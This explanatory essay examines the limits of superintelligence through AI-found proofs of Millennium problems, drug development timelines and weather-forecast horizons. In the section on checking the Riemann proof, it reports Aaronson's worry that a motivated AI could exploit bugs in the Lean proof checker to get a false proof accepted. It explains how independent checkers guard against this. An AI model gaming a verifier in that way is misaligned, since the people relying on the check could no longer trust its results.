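Whether a statement has a short proof is a question in NP, because a computer can check a proposed proof in polynomial time. It is also NP-hard. For example, "These guests can sit at three tables with enemies apart" is a mathematical statement, and a valid seating plan is most of its proof. A fast method for finding short proofs would therefore also find seating plans quickly.

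In March 1956, 15 years before anyone defined NP-completeness, Gödel wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann and asked how quickly the number of steps needed to check whether a statement has a proof of length n must grow with n on the best possible machine. If it grew only about as fast as n or n², he wrote, a machine could replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions. They could choose an enormous n, and if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking about the problem further.

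In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven "Millennium" problems, including P versus NP. On the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow recalls people joking at the time that a proof of P = NP would be worth $7 million, because its discoverer could use it to solve the other six.

### What AI proved in 2026

AI solved two of those six problems in 2026 without any such method. The first was whether, under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, the speed of a flow that starts smoothly can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows that it can. In its solution, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches out like spaghetti. The vortex shrinks as it speeds up, which keeps its energy finite. No real fluid can move infinitely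 fast, so the equations stop describing real fluids at that point.

OpenAI's researchers told some groups of AI agents to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem, for fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents to Navier–Stokes, gave them that solution and passed useful ideas from group to group. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and found its proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. A version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, took another 17 hours.

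Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the agents relied heavily on a strategy by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had built breakdowns by combining infinitely many layers of well-behaved flow. The prize problem required a smooth force, but the force in their construction was not smooth, and the AI found a way to make it so. An OpenAI researcher put the cost of the computation at several million dollars.

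On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 groups of problems. It had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. This is much closer to making a wish than the guided effort on Navier–Stokes, but it failed more than 90% of the time, and some of the successes were only partial.

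One of the results concerns how many colours are needed to colour every point on an infinite flat plane so that no two points exactly one metre apart share a colour. Seven are enough, and mathematicians had already used a set of 1,581 points to prove that four are too few. OpenAI ruled out five by proving that if five colours were enough, there would also be a tidier colouring with five, and then that no such colouring exists. Gasarch had first assumed that it did this by searching for a larger set of points.

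Gasarch was most impressed by OpenAI's proof about arithmetic progressions, which are evenly spaced numbers such as 5, 11, 17, 23 and 29. Paul Erdős and Paul Turán had conjectured that a set of positive whole numbers contains progressions of every length if the sum 1/a + 1/b + 1/c + … over its members grows without limit. In 2020, mathematicians proved this for progressions of three terms. Gasarch thought people might be able to prove it for four terms but not for more, whereas OpenAI's proof covers every length.

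The Riemann hypothesis was proved on 20 November. It implies that the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes up to n never grows much faster than √n. There are 37,607,912,018 primes up to a trillion, and the estimate is too high by only 38,263, while √n is a million. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who announced the proof, had guided Claude from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

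### Checking 17.4 million lines

Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as 17.4 million lines of Lean code. At one line a second, a person would need about 200 days to read it nonstop. An independently written program checked it in less than 28 minutes, according to the log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). Mathematicians had been looking for a proof since 1859, so this is an extreme case of a solution that is easy to check but hard to find.

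Software can confirm that each step of a proof follows from the last, but people must still check that the formal statement means what they intended. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis because Lean's shared library, Mathlib, already contained a statement that experts had vetted. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement.

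A checker with a bug could also accept a false proof. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) notes that past bugs in the Lean proof checker allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such flaws. He saw no sign that this had happened. The Riemann proof also passed several checkers that different people had written in different programming languages, so a bug in one would not have been enough for a false proof to pass them all.

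Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, so many were more interested in why it was true than in having it confirmed. Alpöge did not release an ordinary paper explaining the argument. Terence Tao of UCLA compares AI that solves problems for mathematicians to machines that lift weights for people at the gym (The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026)). A request for an explanation would be harder to turn into a test, because no program can check whether a reader has understood.

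### Predictions that failed

Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. In his 2014 book, Bostrom imagined an AI turning the solar system into computing hardware to work on the Riemann hypothesis, which is far more hardware than Claude needed.

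Fortnow wrote in 2022 that computers were a long way from being able to fill in the details of one of his informal proofs and verify it. He now says on the blog Computational Complexity that he failed to imagine computers would be finding the proofs themselves within five years.

These predictions relied largely on how long the problems had gone unsolved and how weak earlier AI had been. Neither fact showed how hard the problems would be for a better mathematician. Nobody had proved that the Riemann hypothesis had no proof of manageable length, or that finding one would take an enormous search. The age of another open problem is likewise not enough reason to call it impossible for a superintelligence.

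The successes don't show that AI can solve every open problem, either. OpenAI's model failed on most of the problems it received in October, and a famous problem may be easier than an obscure one. Experts have also been wrong in the other direction. Aaronson often heard colleagues say they were extremely confident that the exponent of matrix multiplication was 2, which would have meant that much faster methods were still undiscovered. In November, AI proved that the exponent is 9/4, at least for methods that use only ordinary arithmetic.

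### Limits that AI proved

That result is one of three lower bounds from November that also apply to the systems that proved them. Each bound covers only certain kinds of computation.

The proofs of VP ≠ VNP concern the permanent of a square grid of numbers. Suppose n guests each accept only some of n chairs. The grid has a row for each guest and a column for each chair, with a 1 where the guest accepts the chair and a 0 where they don't. The permanent is the number of ways to give every guest their own acceptable chair. For two guests with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it is ad + bc. The determinant is the same sum with some of the plus signs changed to minus, which gives ad − bc for two guests.

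The determinant's minus signs allow shortcuts that make it much easier to compute than the permanent. For n = 100, computing a determinant takes about a million steps, while the best known methods for the permanent take around 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰. In the late 1970s, Leslie Valiant conjectured that no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent.

Anthropic proved that such a circuit needs at least 2 to the power of a constant times (log n)^(4/3) gates. Aaronson reports that OpenAI's proof, released later the same day, has 5/4 in place of 4/3. A polynomial such as n³ is 2 to the power 3 × log n, so both bounds eventually exceed it and every other polynomial, but only when n is large. If the constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, then at n = 1,024 Anthropic's bound is about 3 million gates. OpenAI's is about 225,000, which is less than the number of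 entries in the grid. The best known circuits at that size have about 10³⁰⁸ gates. The bounds hold in every number system with the usual arithmetic rules except those where 1 + 1 = 0. In those, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant.

According to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), a circuit that multiplies two n-by-n matrices using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division needs at least n^2.25 / 2 multiplications or divisions. For n = 10,000, that is 500 million.

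Real computers can also work with digits. To multiply both 3 and 5 by 7, for example, a computer can multiply 3,005 by 7 to get 21,035, then read off 21 and 35. Reading off digits is not one of the four arithmetic operations, so the bound doesn't cover methods that use it. The trick may not reduce the total work, since longer numbers take more work to multiply. Gasarch expects the same bound to hold for circuits that work on individual bits, but nobody has proved it.

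The third bound concerns the Fourier transform, which converts N measurements of a signal, such as a sound recording, into the strengths of the frequencies it contains. The standard method, the fast Fourier transform, takes about N log N steps. OpenAI proved that the minimum is about N√(log N) for circuits made of linear gates, which can only multiply values by fixed constants and add the results. For a million measurements, log N is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so these circuits can improve on the fast Fourier transform by a factor of at most roughly 4.5, ignoring constants. The bound doesn't apply to circuits that multiply two measurements or work on their digits.

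| Task | Operations allowed | Proved minimum | Best known method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent of an n-by-n grid | Add, multiply | 2 to the power of a constant times (log n)^(4/3) | About 2ⁿ |
| Multiplying two n-by-n matrices | Add, subtract, multiply, divide | Half of n^(9/4) multiplications or divisions | About n^(9/4) |
| Fourier transform of N measurements | Multiply by constants, add | About N√(log N) | About N√(log N) |

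For the last two tasks, a superintelligence that used only the listed operations could still reduce constants and other small factors.

### P versus NP in December 2026

P versus NP remains open. On 25 November, Aaronson felt for the first time that a proof was near, but on 3 December Fortnow still expected none in his lifetime. Aaronson had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then raised it to 96% after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP.

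Fortnow is doubtful mainly because a proof of P ≠ NP has to rule out every efficient algorithm, including every possible neural network, and nobody has a good way to reason about all of them at once. He does not think VP ≠ VNP provides one, because it concerns circuits that add and multiply, which may be much weaker than ordinary computers and can be much easier to reason about.

A computer can test whether an adding-and-multiplying circuit always outputs zero by feeding it random numbers, because a polynomial that is not always zero rarely equals zero at a random point. Random testing fails for a circuit with 100 on-off switches, because the circuit might light up for only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ settings. Finding out whether any setting lights up such a circuit is NP-hard.

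Some simple arguments provably cannot settle P versus NP. Turing's argument still works if every program can consult the same black box, whatever is in the box. But theorists have constructed one box that would make P equal to NP and another that would make them differ, so no argument that works with every box can settle the question. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP use diagonalisation, the do-the-opposite trick in Turing's argument, but only after other steps. Aaronson suspects that these proofs avoid a similar obstacle for algebraic circuits, though he cannot yet explain how.

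Under Fortnow's post, a reader named Patrick replied that AI may soon do centuries' worth of mathematical research in months or even days. Being sure that AI will fail is then like being sure that people would fail even after centuries of work. Patrick gave the example of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Its proof had to rule out every possible arrangement, which must once have seemed as hopeless as ruling out every algorithm.

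This is a good reason not to be confident that a proof is decades away. The leading plan for proving VP ≠ VNP relied on algebraic geometry, but Fortnow says Anthropic's proof uses essentially none, so even a month ago the lack of a promising approach was a poor guide to how soon a proof would come. But Aaronson's optimism comes from the pace of recent results, and he doesn't offer an approach to P versus NP either. The standard axioms may not even be able to settle the question, just as they can't settle the continuum hypothesis, though nobody has shown this for P versus NP.

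### What an answer would change

The Riemann proof illustrates Fortnow's point that either answer to the P versus NP question could leave practice much as it is. If its lines average 40 characters, the proof has about 700 million symbols. Suppose P = NP and a machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second searches for a proof of that length. If its method took n² steps for a proof of n symbols, the search would finish in half a second. It would take about 11 years with n³ steps and more than 7 billion years with n⁴, although all three methods run in polynomial time.

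If P ≠ NP, no fast method can find every short proof, but Claude found this proof without such a method. Mathematicians choose problems that connect to what they already know, and those connections may guide a search that would otherwise be hopeless. AI could go on proving important theorems for centuries without encountering the worst cases that make proof search NP-hard.

Fortnow asks what, besides breaking codes, P = NP would let people do that they can't already do by other means. One answer is the use Gödel had in mind, a fast and complete search for proofs up to a given length. When OpenAI's model fails to solve a problem, the statement may be false, its shortest proof may be too long to find, the axioms may be too weak to settle it, or the model may have missed a short proof. A fast, complete search could at least rule out the last possibility, so mathematicians would know when to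 stop looking for a short proof.

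## Wishing for a cure

A computer checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in less than half an hour. No computer can check a cure that way, because a drug is a cure only if the patients who take it get better. But the search for a drug often involves predicting the shape of a protein, a problem that looks more like mathematics. Critics of superintelligence used to cite that problem as an example of exponential difficulty.

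### Beads on a grid

Proteins carry out most of the processes in living cells, and most drugs act by attaching to one. A protein is a chain of amino acids, often hundreds of them, that folds into a particular shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does and which drugs fit it. Naam argued that hard problems would slow AI down. In a passage quoted by Gwern, he wrote that even some important cases of protein folding are "exponentially difficult".

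Theorists study this difficulty in a simplified model that the biophysicist Ken Dill proposed in 1985. Each amino acid is a bead of type H, which avoids water, or type P, which doesn't. The chain lies on a square grid with at most one bead at each crossing, and neighbours in the chain must also be neighbours on the grid. A fold scores a point for each pair of H beads that are neighbours on the grid but not in the chain. The fold with the most points has the lowest energy.

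The chain H-P-P-H has five possible shapes, ignoring rotations and reflections. Only the U shape, with a bead at each corner of a square, brings the two H beads together, so it is the best fold. A chain of 100 beads has more than 10⁴¹ shapes. In 1998, one group proved that finding the best fold is NP-hard on a flat grid, and another proved the same for a three-dimensional grid. The three-dimensional proof uses chains designed so that their best folds give the answers to packing problems, like the one about loading boxes into vans.

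Predicting the shape a natural protein takes is a different problem from finding the best fold of an arbitrary chain, and it can be much easier. An arbitrary chain could be one that somebody designed to be hard to fold, but natural selection would remove a protein that needed a billion years to fold, because it would be useless. Real proteins typically fold within microseconds to minutes, far too quickly to try every shape. Some never reach their lowest-energy fold and work well in another stable shape.

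### What AlphaFold predicts

In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of most of the proteins in a blind contest with close to the accuracy of laboratory measurements. It starts by looking up similar proteins in other species. Suppose the 12th amino acid in a human protein has a positive charge and the 80th has a negative one. If the 80th is positive in most species where the 12th is negative, the two probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one would have broken the contact unless the other changed too. AlphaFold combines many such clues with patterns it learned from about 170,000 structures already measured in laboratories. It then predicts each atom's position and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

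*AI in Drug R&D* (Shaywitz, 2026) describes protein folding as an unusually favourable problem for AI. Decades of experiments had supplied correct answers to learn from, and folding is similar enough across species for researchers to pool the data. AlphaFold lacks such data for a random chain of amino acids, which has no relatives in other species and may not have a stable shape. The general problem of predicting how any chain will fold is as hard as it was before AlphaFold.

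AlphaFold 2 also predicts a single shape, but many proteins switch between several shapes, and some have parts with no fixed shape. A drug may fit into a pocket that is open only some of the time. Newer models capture some of these changes. A 2026 review, *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, suggests that one predicted shape can be enough if the protein spends most of its time in a shape that a drug can bind to.

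Even a perfect prediction of how a molecule binds to a protein would leave most of the work of finding a cure undone. Enough of the molecule also has to reach the right tissue, and it has to make the patient better without affecting other proteins. Shaywitz notes that databases list more than a million molecules known to act on proteins, but only thousands of drugs are on the market.

### From a target to a patient

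Researchers first choose a target, usually a protein that seems to drive the disease. They design a molecule that acts on it, test the molecule in cells and then in animals, and finally run trials in people.

Insilico Medicine (2026), which designs drugs with AI, says early discovery usually takes two and a half to four years, but takes the company 12 to 18 months on average. Steven Paul and colleagues estimated in 2010 that the safety tests before human trials take about a year and that 69% of candidates pass. For the human trials, AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives figures from the US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

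| Step | Usual time | Share that moves on | What computation shortens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target, designing a molecule and testing it in the laboratory | 2.5–4 years | Varies | Most of the design work |
| Safety tests in animals | About 1 year | 69% | Little, except by rejecting bad molecules early |
| Phase 1: safety and dose in 20–100 people | Several months | About 70% | Planning and paperwork |
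| Phase 2: signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | About 33% | Planning, paperwork and finding suitable patients |
| Phase 3: benefit and safety in 300–3,000 patients | 1–4 years | 25–30% | Planning, paperwork and finding suitable patients |

By the FDA's figures, only six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter human trials get through all three phases. Industry surveys find a similar overall rate, though more drugs pass Phase 3 and fewer pass Phase 1. The whole process can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion, according to *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026). Some of the delay is deliberate because it protects patients from unsafe drugs (Fortune, 2025).

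AI has helped drug development most with finding molecules, which Santoro (2026) argues was never the costly, failure-prone part of making a medicine. In *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026), the investor Bijan Salehizadeh says the biggest costs are in Phases 2 and 3 of clinical trials. He fears that AI will help there mainly with statistics and writing, not with recruiting patients at hundreds of hospitals.

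### Four years cut to one day

Suppose a drug takes eleven years to reach patients, four for discovery and seven for testing in people. If a superintelligence cuts discovery to one day, the total falls to seven years and a day. Discovery is more than 1,400 times faster, but the whole process is only about 1.6 times faster. Halving the length of the trials without speeding up discovery would bring the total to seven and a half years, which is nearly as good.

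The head of the drug company Novartis expects a similar saving. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Health & biomed*, he thinks AI will cut drug development from twelve years to eight within a decade.

The example assumes that the drug works. At the FDA's rates, about 16 drugs have to enter trials for one to succeed. A machine that designed a thousand new molecules every day wouldn't change this ratio if its molecules failed as often as everyone else's, and there wouldn't be enough patients to test them all. A machine that chose better molecules could help much more. If it doubled the share of drugs that pass Phase 2, from 33% to 66%, only about eight would have to enter trials for one to succeed. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a paper led by Andreas Bender and co-written by Shaywitz, compares equal improvements in speed, cost and success rate at each stage and finds that improving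 success around Phase 2 helps most.

There is little sign of this improvement so far. Bilodeau reports that AI-discovered drugs tend to do better than others in Phase 1, but that the advantage might not last. Verge Genomics used AI to find a drug for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug never got beyond an early trial. Primack and Rychlewski say that AI-derived drugs run into the same difficulty as others in Phase 2, where a drug first has to show that it works. The blogger Dubach notes that Isomorphic Labs, the company that grew out of AlphaFold, leads on computational benchmarks but is behind its competitors in clinical trials.

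### AI-designed drugs in people

The newest AI-designed drug to be tested in a person is ISM9528, a painkiller from Insilico. Its first trial, in Abu Dhabi in October and November 2026, had one volunteer, the company's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov. He took 25 mg on the first day, 45 mg on the fourth and 90 mg on the seventh. Staff passed electric current into his ankle, put his hands in ice water and painted his torso with capsaicin, the compound that makes chillies hot. They also drew blood 32 times, until one of his veins collapsed.

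Nexithon Technologies' *The CEO Swallowed His Own AI-Designed Painkiller* (2026) reports that the drug went from selection to its first human dose in four months. By its account, the trial confirmed that the drug was safe and that half of it left the body in about nine hours, but did not show that it relieves pain. A trial on one person can't really confirm safety either, because a side effect that occurs in one person in 20 has a 95% chance of not appearing in a single volunteer.

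Much more is known about rentosertib, Insilico's pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico's AI proposed both the target, a protein called TNIK, and the molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that this work took about 18 months and that the drug then passed a safety trial in 78 healthy people.

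In the next trial, 71 patients took either a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured how much air each patient could breathe out after a full breath. According to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025), that volume rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 ml in the 17 on placebo.

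The groups were so small that chance could explain the difference. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, was 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the highest dose and −116.1 to 75.6 ml for placebo. Combining the two gives a difference of about 119 ml, with an interval from roughly −11 to 249 ml, which includes zero. Insilico first announced a larger difference because it reported the placebo group's loss as 62.3 ml (BioSpace's *Insilico Aces Second Mid-Stage IPF Trial in a Row*). Seven patients on the highest dose had serious adverse events, compared with three on placebo.

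Insilico's Phase 3 trial of rentosertib gave its first patient a dose in September 2026. Respiratory Therapy reports that the trial will enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China, treat them for 52 weeks and compare how quickly their lung capacity declines. AIAIAI.FYI estimates that the main results will come in October 2029. By then, testing will have taken more than eight and a half years, since Insilico announced the molecule in February 2021. A machine that found the target and molecule instantly would have saved 18 months out of about ten years.

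Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is closer to approval, and the FDA should decide on it in early 2027. In two Phase 3 trials with 693 and 1,108 participants (Dermatology Times, 2026), about 70% of patients who took it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with about 12% on placebo. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) reports that 33% and 25% of patients on zasocitinib in the two trials had completely clear skin, compared with 3% and 4% on apremilast, an existing drug.

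Whether this counts as an AI drug is disputed. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered it, used physics simulations and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, but the company's head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved drug". Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, so even a drug with such strong results will have taken about seven years to reach a decision.

### Amodei's limits on intelligence

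Dario Amodei, who expects AI to cure most diseases, discusses these delays in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), he borrows an idea from economics, pointing out that an air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots doesn't help much if it has run out of planes. He suggests asking how much being smarter helps with a task and what else the task needs.

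The AI he has in mind is already extremely capable. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeats his definition of it as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on the essay, lists five factors that would still limit such a machine:

- Experiments take time. Cells need days to grow, and a patient may need months to respond.
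- Some questions need data that nobody has collected.
- Some systems are so complex that even a far better mind could predict them only slightly better, as with the weather.
- People may refuse to take part, and laws may require their consent or a regulator's approval.
- Physical laws set absolute limits.

Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around most of these limits over time, for example by inventing better experiments, although physical laws would remain. He therefore describes AI as a "virtual biologist" that does everything biologists do, including deciding which experiments to run, and not just as a tool for analysing data. AI for Less Suffering quotes his prediction that this could make discoveries at least ten times as frequent and fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years.

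His main reason is that much of the progress in biology comes from a few discoveries that make many others possible. CRISPR, a tool for editing genes, comes from a defence that bacteria use against viruses. Biologists first saw signs of this defence in the 1980s, but took about 25 years to turn it into a tool. A machine that made such connections sooner could save decades, even if experiments took just as long.

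Amodei also argues that trials are slow partly because most drugs don't work very well, and that an excellent drug would need less testing. The statistics partly support him, because the number of patients needed to detect a benefit falls with the square of the benefit's size. A drug with three times the effect needs only a ninth as many patients. About 70% of patients improved on zasocitinib, compared with 12% on placebo, so about a dozen patients in each group would have been enough to detect the benefit.

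However well a drug works, a trial needs about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of including at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. If the side effect takes five years to appear, the trial must also last that long, unless regulators approve the drug first and watch for problems afterwards.

Amodei's example of a fast success is the COVID-19 vaccines, which regulators authorised in less than a year. Those trials enrolled tens of thousands of people during a pandemic, so enough of the placebo group fell ill within months to show that the vaccines worked. Alzheimer's disease develops over many years, so a trial of a drug to prevent it can't collect cases as quickly. If trials still take seven years, drugs that fulfil Amodei's promise to eliminate cancer and Alzheimer's within a decade must enter human testing by about 2029.

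Testing a procedure instead of a single molecule can save time. Primack and Rychlewski mention a Phase 3 trial by Merck and Moderna in which AI chooses tumour targets for each cancer patient. If regulators approve such a procedure, doctors can adapt the treatment to each new patient without a separate trial, but the procedure itself must first be tested in one.

### Could a model replace the experiment?

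If a computer could simulate a patient accurately enough, nobody would need to wait for a trial. Naam objected that exact simulation is out of reach even in chemistry. Describing the exact quantum state of 100 particles that each have only two possible states takes 2¹⁰⁰ numbers in general, and a human cell has about 100 trillion atoms.

Gwern replies that chemists don't need exact answers and already use approximations that are much easier to compute. A quantum computer could also simulate some molecules directly. This is a good answer to the claim that exponential difficulty makes simulation useless. Engineers design aeroplanes without tracking every molecule of air, and AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape without tracking every movement of its atoms.

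But drug design can require very accurate approximations. At room temperature, an error of about 1.6% of the energy of a single carbon–carbon bond changes the predicted strength of a drug's binding tenfold. Chemists can check such predictions within days by making the molecule and measuring how well it binds, so they can find where an approximation fails and improve it.

The effect on a patient is much harder to check. Daphne Koller, an AI researcher who founded the drug company insitro, thinks the main obstacle is ignorance of biology. According to Shaywitz, she rejects the idea that people already know enough about the human body for a sufficiently clever AI to work out the cures. She argues that AI is getting good at making keys, but often for the wrong locks. Jack Scannell, who co-wrote the Bender paper, adds that feeding AI data from poor biological models only produces wrong answers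 faster.

Suppose two theories of a disease fit every measurement anyone has made, but a drug would help patients under one theory and harm them under the other. However hard it thinks, a superintelligence would need a new measurement to tell which theory is true.

A superintelligence could still choose its experiments far better than people do. Suppose a disease has one cause among 1,000 candidates, and each experiment takes a month and gives a yes or a no. A laboratory that tests the candidates one at a time might need 999 months, or 83 years. If each experiment could test any group of candidates together, ten would be enough, because each answer could halve the number that remain. Nine could not guarantee an answer, because nine yes-or-no results have only 512 possible combinations. The laboratory could even finish in a month by numbering the candidates in binary and running all ten experiments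 at once, each to find one digit of the cause's number. Real experiments are noisier and rarely allow such convenient groups, but good planning could still save a lot of time.

Koller doesn't think researchers must understand the whole body first. "We don't need a universal causal model in order to make medicines," she writes. She recommends measuring how human cells and tissues respond to changes, then building models for particular diseases. Shaywitz adds that a model can be useful without explaining anything if something doctors can measure now reliably predicts what will happen to the patient later.

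A blood test that showed after a month whether a drug would slow Alzheimer's could shorten a trial by years. But researchers first have to establish that the test predicts the outcome, which means following patients until the outcome is clear. Koller observes that no amount of computing power can make a neurodegenerative disease progress faster. Companies also have less reason to pay for validating such a test, because it helps their competitors as much as it helps them.

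A superintelligence might validate some tests without waiting, by comparing blood samples that hospitals stored years ago with what later happened to the patients. This would work only for diseases with suitable records. It would also be less reliable for a new kind of drug, because a test that predicts how a disease develops without treatment, or with older drugs, may not predict how it develops with the new one.

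## Wishing to know and steer the weather

Amodei's list of limits on intelligence includes complex systems that even a far better mind could predict only slightly better. The weather may be one of them. Long forecasts fail largely because nobody knows exactly what the air is doing now, and small gaps in that knowledge soon grow into large errors. A shortage of computing power isn't the problem, since Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a model that produces a 15-day forecast in less than a minute on a single chip.

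### How fast errors grow

A system is chaotic if a tiny difference in its starting state grows exponentially, so two almost identical starts lead to completely different outcomes. The error-doubling time is how long a small error takes to double.

Suppose a couple wants to know whether it will rain at their wedding in six weeks. Assume that weather errors double every two days, that today's temperature readings are off by a quarter of a degree, and that a forecast is useless once it is off by 8 degrees. Getting from 0.25 to 8 takes five doublings, so the forecast lasts ten days. Instruments a thousand times as accurate would allow about ten more doublings (2¹⁰ is 1,024), or about 20 more days. Adding another 20 days would require instruments a million times as accurate as today's. The couple needs a forecast for day 42, which is 16 doublings beyond day ten, so the instruments would have to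 be about 65,000 times as accurate as today's everywhere in the atmosphere.

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) calls these logarithmic returns. The same arithmetic applies to a 2ⁿ search, where a computer a million times faster raises the largest feasible n by only about 20.

### Lorenz's finite horizon

Even this may be too optimistic. Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist who discovered chaos in a simple weather model in the early 1960s, argued in 1969 that errors grow faster at smaller scales. A thundercloud can change beyond recognition within an hour, while a weather system 1,000 km wide lasts for days. A mistake about the cloud therefore grows quickly, then spreads to larger and larger features.

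To see why this might limit every forecast, suppose that errors in features 1,000 km wide take seven days to ruin the forecast. Errors in features half as wide take three and a half days to reach the 1,000 km ones, and each further halving of the width also halves the time. If the instruments measure everything correctly down to 1,000 km, so that errors start at 500 km, the forecast lasts 7 + 3.5 = 10.5 days. If errors start at 250 km, it lasts 12.25 days. Each improvement adds half as much time as the one before, so the total never reaches 14 days. If the instruments missed only gusts a metre wide, the forecast would still fall short of 14 days, by less than a second.

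If forecast errors take a fixed time to double, better instruments can always extend the forecast, even if each extra day is harder to gain than the last. If Lorenz is right, there is a limit to how far ahead we can forecast that neither better instruments nor greater intelligence could extend.

The two-week figure predates Lorenz's argument. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. Lorenz later acknowledged that his 1969 model left out important processes, including those that drive large storms. More realistic simulations have since put the limit at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

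### Testing the horizon with AI

Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. They took 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. For each, they ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, and calculated how to change each starting value slightly to reduce the error. They adjusted the values and repeated this hundreds of times, at first matching only two days of weather, then gradually more.

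After ten days, the average squared error was 86% lower than in forecasts from the usual starting data, and each of the 732 forecasts improved by at least 77%. For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim tuned the starting data to match 32 days of weather. Those forecasts stayed useful, by the usual standard, for 27.5 days.

But no forecaster could have made these forecasts, because the tuning used the weather they were meant to predict. The tuning could also adjust about ten million numbers, so it may have compensated for GraphCast's faults as well as correcting measurement errors. To check, Vonich and Hakim gave the tuned starting conditions to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather. At four days, the tuning cut GraphCast's error by 62% but Pangu-Weather's by only 21%. This was partly because Pangu-Weather could not use all of the tuned data, but much of the improvement was probably specific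 to GraphCast. Forecasters could apply the average of all 732 corrections without knowing the future, but that average reduced errors by only 1–2%.

Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on large-scale weather, in which case Lorenz's horizon would not apply. Their GraphCast results are limited evidence for this because the version they ran divides the world into squares about 110 km wide, which are too large to represent the thunderclouds where small errors can grow.

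*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI models forecast so well because their training data leave out small, fast features. The models learn the average effect of those features on the large-scale weather, but not how errors in them grow. The researchers tested this in a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. AI models trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast them about seven times better than models trained on the full data, which reproduced something like the rapid error growth Lorenz described.

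Pangu-Weather showed a similar trade-off. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version with one-hour steps gave them for only 2.0 days but had much faster growth of small errors. The hourly version takes 24 times as many steps, and each step can add a mistake, so this comparison alone doesn't identify the cause. The toy atmosphere is better evidence, because models given only its slow variables mostly failed to reproduce the rapid growth even with the shortest steps.

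Newer AI models that produce many forecasts at once to show the range of possible weather may do no better. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 forecasts from each of four such models, all starting on 26 June 2021. In three models, the forecasts already differed as much as they could at a scale of 400 km, so there was no growth to observe. The fourth, NeuralGCM, began with less than a tenth as much variation and did not show the expected rapid growth. One starting date is thin evidence, but the result fits what Hassanzadeh and colleagues found.

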